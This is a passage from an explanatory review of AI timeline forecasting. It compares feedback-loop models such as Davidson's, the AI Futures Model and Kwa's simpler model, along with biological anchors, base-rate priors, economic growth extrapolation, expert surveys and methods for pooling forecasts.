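Each run of this Monte Carlo simulation produces a date for AGI, or no date if the run reaches the year 2100 without it. When the 10,000 results are sorted from earliest to latest, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is the median. Epoch AI's *Monte Carlo analysis* puts the 10th percentile for AGI at the start of 2029, the median in 2043 and the 90th percentile in 2100 or later. AI automated the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of the runs.

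Davidson was at least as interested in the speed of the transition. In the median run, AI took 2.9 years to go from automating 20% of the economy to automating all of it, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median for research and development was longer, at 4.3 years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. People had called such gradual change a "slow takeoff", a name Davidson disliked because he did not consider three years slow for a change this large.

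The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and that with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is about a decade or more earlier than his original median, although the feedback loop in the model is the same.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is similar in structure to Davidson's, but it uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute that AGI requires. Its 33 inputs include the growth of the leading company's staff and computing power, the current doubling time of the horizon, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The project says that data support only some of the values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

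The first stage, automating coding, starts from METR's trend but plots the horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon's growth rate can change over time. If companies run short of chips or money around 2030, effective compute and the horizon both grow more slowly. If AI speeds up research, both grow faster. The model extends the trend to the horizon that the forecaster considers necessary for the Automated Coder (AC) to find how much effective compute the AC requires. It then uses an S-shaped curve to estimate the share of coding that AI can do at each level of effective compute up to that point.

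The project also defined AC more precisely for this purpose. An AI is an AC if a present-day company that replaced all its human coders with the AI, and gave it 5% of the company's computing power, would progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

**Automating research taste.** Once AI does the coding, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it has too few chips to run them all, so its choice of experiments matters more and more. The project calls this skill "research taste", which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model places the AI's taste on the range found among human researchers and raises it as effective compute grows. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when it becomes an AC, if taste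 improves fast, or if automated coding speeds up research a great deal.

**The explosion.** In the third stage, the loop runs mainly through taste. Better AI chooses better experiments, which produce better AI. As in the formula with r, the pace depends on whether these improvements outweigh the growing difficulty of research. With Lifland's median inputs, a doubling of software efficiency improves the AI's taste by about 19%, while the next doubling needs about 24% more research effort. Because taste improves too little to make up for the extra effort, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last.

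The inputs are so uncertain that this median case is not very informative by itself. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter through improvements in taste alone. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the takeoff model the project had published with *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The fastest explosions usually occur in these runs.

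The other runs can still reach superintelligence, because the company's computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. The April 2025 model left out the growth in computing power, and its results were more "binary", with more probability on very fast and very slow takeoffs. The project looked into the difference only briefly, but its best guess was that including this growth explains most of it.

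In the model, an early AC tends to bring a steeper explosion. Among runs that reach the older superhuman coder milestone in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the April model's median case, about twice the share in all runs. Part of this comes from a correlation the project built in because it expects the inputs that make coding improve quickly to make taste improve quickly too. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. If AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then, which might make the explosion that follows faster. Anyone who combines a date for AC with a separate estimate of what happens next has to decide how the two are related.

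### From the model's output to a published forecast

The project runs the model many times with random inputs, as Epoch AI did with Davidson's model. Its forecasters then adjust the results by hand. The first column below shows the model's output with Lifland's inputs at the end of 2025, and the second shows what he believed at the time.

| | Model's output | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AC, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
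| AC, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), median | mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Superintelligence within one year of AC | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of AC | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved AC later and made the steps after it faster. The model covers only research on AI software, so it leaves out AI that designs chips, builds factories or enlarges the economy that pays for them. Lifland thought these effects would matter most when better research taste alone didn't produce an explosion, which is why the three-year figure rose much more than the one-year figure.

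Kokotajlo kept the model's median for his inputs and widened the interval on both sides. He trusted the model less for the speed of an explosion than for the date of AC, although he knew of no better model for either. He also didn't expect much evidence about the explosion in the next year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

A modeller can also get a date without random draws by setting every input to its median and running the model once. This makes the model easier to explain, but the result can differ from the median of the simulations, because inputs interact and because the date can move later by more than it can move earlier. Davidson's preferred settings, for example, gave AGI in 2040, three years before the median of the 10,000 runs.

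In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had delayed their predictions by years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast, 2027, with the result of a single run of the new model at median inputs. Some also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, although the inputs were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

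### A model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the work on time horizons, found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to one of its inputs. In February 2026 he published a much smaller one, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours. Two equations contain the whole loop:

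growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

S is again software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and H is the effective compute at which this share reaches one half. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L / (1 − f) is the human labour available for each such task. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the same staff can put a hundred times as much work into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from extra labour and extra computing power. The larger β is, the harder each further gain in efficiency becomes.

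Kwa deliberately made some assumptions that slow progress in the model. AI never automates the last fraction of the work, the remaining human tasks slow everything else, and the model has no separate research taste that could rise beyond the human range. Even so, the median date for 99% automation was in the second half of 2032, and most of the runs Kwa plotted reached that level by the mid-2030s.

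He then did a sensitivity analysis to find out how much each input affects the answer. He set one input at a time to a series of fixed values and let the others vary at random as before.

| Input | Range | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| How fast software gains get harder (β) | 0.3 to 1 | large |
| Gain in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% of tasks | 4.5-fold to 67-fold | large |
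| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | modest |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs | 12% to 35% | modest |
| Combined returns to labour and chips (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 | modest |

It is hard to move the median past 2036 by changing only one input in the table. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is still 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down.

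However, 99% automation is not an intelligence explosion. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so a hundredfold labour uplift makes research only 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21), which most people wouldn't call an explosion. The model predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035, but growth in computing power contributes more to this than growth in labour. METR presents the model as a forecast of when AI takes over research, not of what follows.

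### Detail against fragility

Kwa's main complaint about the larger model is the input for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing this number alone could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

The change in the amount of progress needed for each successive doubling has so much influence because AC is many doublings away and the change compounds. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon required for AC was 125 years of human work, which is 18 doublings from a horizon of one hour. If every doubling takes the same amount of progress, reaching AC takes 18 times as much progress as the first doubling. If each takes 10% less than the last, it takes only 8.5 times as much, and if each takes 5% more, it takes 28 times as much. Such small differences between doublings are too small to detect in METR's data. Kokotajlo's required horizon was much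 lower, but changing to a plain exponential trend still delayed AC from 2029 to 2034 in his forecast.

Kwa proposed dropping time horizons and starting from uplift. He thought even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower intervals. The builders of the larger model doubted this, because there was so little evidence about uplift or its trend. They also thought his model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain than his model's output suggested, but he did not want to widen the model's ranges to match, because the extra uncertainty came from things the model left out.

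If nobody knows whether the doublings are getting easier, a forecast that depends on time horizons should have a wide interval, so the 21-year swing does not show that the larger model is wrong. Removing the input only hides the uncertainty. But Kwa is right that using time horizons creates some of it, because a forecaster can be unsure how horizons grow beyond a year and still have a fair idea of how much AI helps researchers now. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that uplift would be the better trend to extend if the data existed, and by August 2026 he and his colleagues were extending it.

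The smaller model also has fragile assumptions that don't appear in its list of inputs. Kwa chose an S-shaped curve for automation mainly because it was simplest, and fixed the growth of staff and chips in advance. He tested neither choice in his sensitivity analysis. A model with 33 inputs at least allows more of its assumptions to be changed.

A more detailed model also has more places where a mistake can go unnoticed. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, comparing single runs at Lifland's median inputs. About two of these five years came from correcting how the model treated AI's help with research. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so its effect on the growth of software efficiency fades, but the old version assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently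 double that growth. The old version also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before a superhuman coder arrived. Another two years came from slower expected growth in staff and chips and from including the computing power that experiments need. New evidence about time horizons explains only about seven months of the change.

The project defends its model by arguing that forecasters who rely on intuition make the same kinds of error, but nobody can find them. Writing the model down let critics and the builders find its errors, and readers can change any input they disagree with. This is a good reason to build such models but a weaker reason to trust the intervals they produce. A simulation draws its inputs at random but uses the same equations every time, so none of the April model's runs could have included the correction that moved its date by two years.

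A model with eight inputs and one with 33 both point to the early 2030s, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two are far from independent. Kwa took his structure from the larger model and based his ranges on other timelines models and on asking around. There is also almost no history of the feedback loop to test either model against, because, as Kwa notes, AI did very little AI research before 2025.

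## Starting from brain-sized computing or from base rates

Trend extrapolations and models of the feedback loop both depend on measurements from the past few years, but two older methods do not. In one, the forecaster estimates how much computing it took to produce a human brain and when a company could afford that much. In the other, the forecaster looks at how often comparable research efforts have succeeded.

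Both methods need a reference class, which is a set of cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. Several classes are usually defensible and each gives a different date, so forecasters take a weighted average of the results. Combining different dates makes the intervals wide. The methods forecast transformative AI and AGI, so neither gives a date for an intelligence explosion itself.

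### How much computing a brain took

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a single transformative model. She took the human brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough, but it is hard to decide what counts as "training" a brain.

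The lowest estimate of the training computation required is based on how much a person's brain does while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations a second. Over the 32 years from birth to maturity, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations. She raised this total about a thousandfold, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

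The largest estimate of the computation required is based on evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 operations a second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 operations.

Her other four anchors use the brain's speed but not its history. They suppose that the model performs about 10^16 operations per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. The training requirement is then

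training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it or made it worse. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to plan long projects might need months of experience for each lesson. K × P^α is the number of lessons required, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters, P. Cotra put P at about 3 × 10^14. If F is 10^16, the horizon is 30 seconds and the model needs about one lesson per parameter, training takes 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or roughly 10^32, operations.

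H was her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into three anchors. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child, after adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
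| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with very long lessons | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Lessons of roughly an hour to several days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Lessons of weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
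| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra narrowed the range slightly by ruling out requirements below 10^23 operations, the amount used to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. That training cost about $1 million. She argued that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a great deal of money trying. She also gave less weight to requirements up to 10^27 operations, with a smaller reduction towards the top of that range.

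### From a requirement to a date

To estimate when each requirement would become affordable, Cotra made three more forecasts. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.

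For each year, these forecasts give the largest affordable training run, measured by the number of operations 2020 algorithms would need for the same result. The probability for that year is the weighted share of the anchors' distributions that lies at or below that number. If the run is equivalent to 3 × 10^34 operations, the medium-horizon anchor contributes half its weight, or 15 percentage points. The three anchors with lower compute requirements contribute most of their combined 35 points, and the two with higher requirements add a little, for a total of a bit under 50%.

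Cotra's curve gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its 10th percentile was 2031 and its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The 90th percentile was after 2100, partly because she assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. The median moved to 2040 with more aggressive inputs and to 2090 with more conservative ones.

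Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, giving 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. The 2036 figure had been about 18% in the original report. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected.

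### What the anchors got right and wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that the amount of computing the brain does is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that he mostly criticized assumptions the report does not make about how people will develop transformative AI.

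The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. After enough decades of falling prices, even rerunning evolution becomes affordable. His other criticism, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little evidence, proved more important.

The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come mainly from more computing power and that better algorithms would multiply its effect. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has displaced current methods. But she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's data show them tripling the value of a given amount of computing every year.

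Her rate came mainly from a study of image recognition. The study retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

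Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra therefore adjusted in the wrong direction, but this explains less than half of the error, because a 16-month halving time means a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, still far short of threefold.

Computing power grew faster too. Her spending and price forecasts for the years after 2025 multiply to 1.9-fold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's figures. With algorithmic progress included, she expected growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and the measured figure is 10.7-fold. (The retrospective puts her expectation at 3.6-fold, but the rates in her report do not multiply to that.) A tenfold increase takes two and a half years at her rate and about one year at the measured rate. A gap of seven orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from the largest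 run she expected in 2025 to the medium-horizon anchor, would therefore close in about 18 years at her rate and about seven at the measured rate.

Her interval was more than seventy years wide, yet the retrospective puts today's forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with the earlier ones at or below her 10th percentile. The width came from the anchors, her estimates of how much progress AI still needed. The error was in the rate of progress, which the model treated as almost certain. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that she had entered the growth rates as single numbers rather than ranges. The retrospective finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

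The retrospective is less convincing when it treats METR's time horizons as a test of the anchors, because H describes the feedback a model gets in training, while METR measures the tasks it can do afterwards. The retrospective concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't transformed the world. But developers train models largely to predict the next word, which is about as short as a horizon can be, and these models now complete tasks that take people many hours. If anything, that counts in favour of the anchors that require less compute.

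With the measured growth rate, the anchors give dates close to those from newer methods. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If training compute grows 10.7-fold a year from there, it reaches the short-horizon median in 2029, the medium-horizon median around the end of 2031 and the evolution anchor in about 2038. Spending probably cannot keep growing at this rate, in which case the later dates are too early. Still, the calculation does not use benchmark scores, so it is a partial check on forecasts that do.

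The method can also serve as a rough upper limit, which is how *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends it. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to reach transformative AI, and researchers may find a route that needs less computing. Someone who expects AI to take much longer than the anchors imply should be able to explain why even that much computing would not be enough, or why nobody will be able to buy it.

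### Seventy years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, who later built the compute-centric model of the feedback loop, started from how long people have been trying to build AGI, which he required to cost no more than a human doing the same work. A "prior" is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. His are "semi-informative" because they use a little information about AI, such as when the field began and what kind of research it is, but not what current systems can do.

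As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, the model treats the effort as a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. In the simplest version each year is one trial. Every year has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Let p be the forecaster's estimate for the first year. Each failure is evidence that the true chance is low, so the estimate falls. If the forecaster starts with a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability, and gives it one "virtual success", the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

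1 / (1/p + n)

The chance of another failure is therefore (1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p + n). To get the chance of failing m times in a row, multiply m such fractions, with n rising by one each time. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years:

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

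AI became a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without AGI. If p = 1/300, the probability of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. If p = 1/100, it is 10 / (99 + 70 + 10), or 5.6%.

For a forecast of a given length, the formula's result depends only on p and the starting year. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026.

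| First-year chance (p) | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from the start of farming, 10,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| 1/100 | 8.1% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| 1/300 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The starting year matters most when the number of failures is much larger than 1/p. Someone who began with p = 1/300 expected a long wait anyway, so 70 failures barely lower their estimate, but they greatly lower the estimate of someone who began with p = 1/2. Starting in 2012 is defensible if modern neural networks count as a new undertaking. Starting when farming began is not defensible, because nobody was trying to build AGI for nearly all of those 10,000 years.

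A forecaster can choose p using a reference class, such as scientific fields that have set out to develop a very ambitious technology. The forecaster could instead use the rate at which new technologies have transformed society, which would give a different p. In this model, the median wait from the first trial is 1/p − 1 years, so p = 1/300 implies that half of such projects succeed within about 300 years. Few fields are old enough to provide direct evidence for that.

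The resulting distribution is extremely wide. With p = 1/300 and 70 failures, its 10th percentile is 2067, its median is 2395, and its 90th percentile is more than 3,000 years away. The later dates are no basis for planning, but they show that a record of failure gives little information about when success will come.

### Counting effort instead of years

Only a handful of people did AI research in 1956, so it seems odd to count that year as equal to a year of research now. Davidson therefore also defined trials by researcher-years and by the computing used to develop AI.

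Counting research effort instead of years can change the forecast a lot. Suppose effort has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and continues to do so. The next ten years will then contain 1.6 times as much effort as the past seventy combined. If one unit is the average effort in a past year, the past contains 70 units and the next decade 112. With p = 1/300 per unit, the chance of AGI within the decade is 112 / (299 + 70 + 112), or 23%, compared with 2.6% when each year counts equally. But if p = 1/300 applies to the small effort of 1956 alone, the chance is 61%. Counting effort makes the model more realistic but also more sensitive to the amount of effort p refers to.

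Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. Using calendar years alone, with p = 1/300, gives about 4% for the same period. The report's central estimate for AGI by the end of the century is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Direct measurements now contain far more information than the age of the field, so these figures are useful only as a starting point for judging how strong the newer evidence must be. To move from 2.6% to an even chance of AGI within ten years, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. Starting from 5.6%, the ratio is 17. Those ratios are high, but years of rapid growth in what AI can do might well meet them. A forecaster who thinks the trends are only weak evidence, however, should stay well below 50%.

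### The growth of the world economy

A third outside view uses economic history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to about twelve thousand years of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Over that period, annual growth rose from almost nothing to about 3% recently. The model allows growth to depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so it produces a distribution of future paths.

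Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that an economic explosion is "essentially inevitable" under this fit, with a median year of 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043, which is about the growth rate Cotra associates with transformative AI.

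These dates come from economic data alone, and their closeness to Cotra's original median does not strongly support either forecast. Like the accelerating curves for time horizons, a curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to output, for example, an economy initially growing at 3% a year becomes infinite after 33 years. Any fit of this form predicts a singularity, and the data affect only its date.

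In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the exact day, but the trend did not last. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman's article for Open Philanthropy acknowledges. His own model also fits recent history poorly, because growth in rich countries has been fairly steady for decades instead of accelerating.

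Roodman considers the infinite result implausible. If the model includes natural resources, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can end in collapse. He therefore reasonably takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a prediction for 2047. The model adds almost nothing to a date estimated from current AI systems. It does weaken the argument that an explosion is unlikely because the economy has always grown steadily, since growth has not been steady over thousands of years.

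## Pooling many judgements, and the case for wide intervals

Forecasters who extend a trend, build a model or pick a reference class choose their own inputs, and those choices explain much of the difference between their dates. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms instead combine many people's answers. This partly cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes they share. The wording of the question and the method of averaging can also move the result by decades.

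### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, whose 2,778 respondents had recently published at leading AI venues.

Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve. Half gave the number of years within which a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read the dates off the average. The published median is therefore the date at which the average probability reaches 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would give.

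The two ways of asking gave very different dates. Respondents asked to name years gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those asked for probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. Perhaps people find it easier to write a small percentage next to a nearby year than to name a date a century away.

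The choice of curve matters much less. The curves AI Impacts used have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data. He found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used curves that matched every point exactly, the combined result barely changed.

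### Every task or every occupation

Question wording has the largest effect on the dates. The gap between the dates for every task and for every occupation appears in all four rounds, and was 69 years in the 2023 survey.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

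Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the questions differ in two ways that could matter. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may well make full automation seem further away.

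Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of the same question and merges the answers. He also uses a different pooling rule, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found seven papers that cite the survey's date for tasks, its date for occupations, or both. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both. Anyone who knows the survey only from citations has probably seen just the earlier date.

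AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey round in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The answers therefore predate all the progress of 2025 and 2026. Between the 2016 and 2024 rounds, the expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years to 18, which moved the expected date from 2061 to 2042. Eight years of the shorter wait are time that had passed, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. About one in ten of the researchers invited replied, leaving 1,580 in the analysis, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. If those staff expect faster progress than other researchers do, a more complete sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

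The 2023 survey also asked directly about an intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

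These answers don't give a date for an explosion, because they count from a milestone that would probably come after one. They show that the typical researcher in the survey thought an explosion was quite possible but didn't expect one. The answers had hardly changed since 2016, although the machines themselves were now expected 14 years sooner.

### A panel that judges its own question

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

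In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, and it published their answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

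The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The 80% interval has no upper end before 2100, because the probability by then is only 80%.

Even the 40% is approximate, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Imagine a panel of three:

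| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. With other combinations, the true median could be somewhat above 40%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when the experts fall in the same order on both questions. People who think AGI more likely probably tend to expect it sooner, so 40% may be close to the true median for the real panel.

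When panellists predict how the panel will answer, readers can also mistake the predicted share for the probability of the outcome. In an earlier wave, experts predicted what share of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as though rapid progress had a 23% probability, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can be very different, because an expert who is certain that exactly 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario gives it no chance of winning a majority.

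The medians also hide how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives an example from the same panel. When asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%. On shorter-term questions, the institute itself says the median expert seems to be underestimating progress on benchmarks.

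### Metaculus and quick polls

On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, anyone can enter a probability distribution over dates and revise it later, and the site combines these into a community forecast. According to a two-year scorecard of the essay *Situational Awareness*, the community forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. If the forecast is roughly lognormal, like the earlier worked example, those two points imply an 80% interval from about 2027 or 2028 to about 2060.

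In late July, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", each with close to two thousand forecasters. The second date is about four years earlier because its question uses a weaker definition. Both forecasts were recorded before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, after which several forecasters moved their dates much earlier.

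Metaculus's forecasts are more current than a survey that takes almost two years to appear, but its forecasters are self-selected and see the community forecast. That forecast can also change a lot. A chart in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* shows the expected wait for AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, so anyone who had planned around the earlier figure would soon have had to abandon the plan.

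A looser definition can bring the date forward to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible. The median answer falls in the three-to-five-year group. The sample is small, but sampling error can explain little of the gap between that answer and 2098.

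### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

We can average the forecasters' curves either by picking a date and averaging the probabilities they give for it, or by picking a probability and averaging the dates at which their curves reach it. The results can differ greatly when forecasters disagree.

Suppose one expert puts all of their probability on dates before 2040, and another puts all of theirs on dates from 2040 onward.

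| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Late expert | 2045 | 2060 | 2095 |
| Average of the probabilities | 2028 | 2040 | 2080 |
| Average of the percentiles | 2036 | 2045 | 2065 |

The 80% interval in the third row runs from 2028, the early expert's 20th percentile, to 2080, the late expert's 80th. The early expert gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2028 and the late expert gives 0%, so the average is 10%. By 2080 the chances are 100% and 80%, which average 90%. The interval covers both experts' ranges and the years between them, to which neither assigns any probability. The pooled median is not much use because it falls in those years.

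Averaging the percentiles gives an interval of 29 years instead of 52. The resulting forecast fits neither expert's view, because the interval starts in 2036, after the early expert's 90th percentile, and the median is 2045, when the late expert thinks the milestone has only just become possible. The width of such an interval is the average of the experts' own widths (8 and 50 years here), so disagreement about the median does not widen it.

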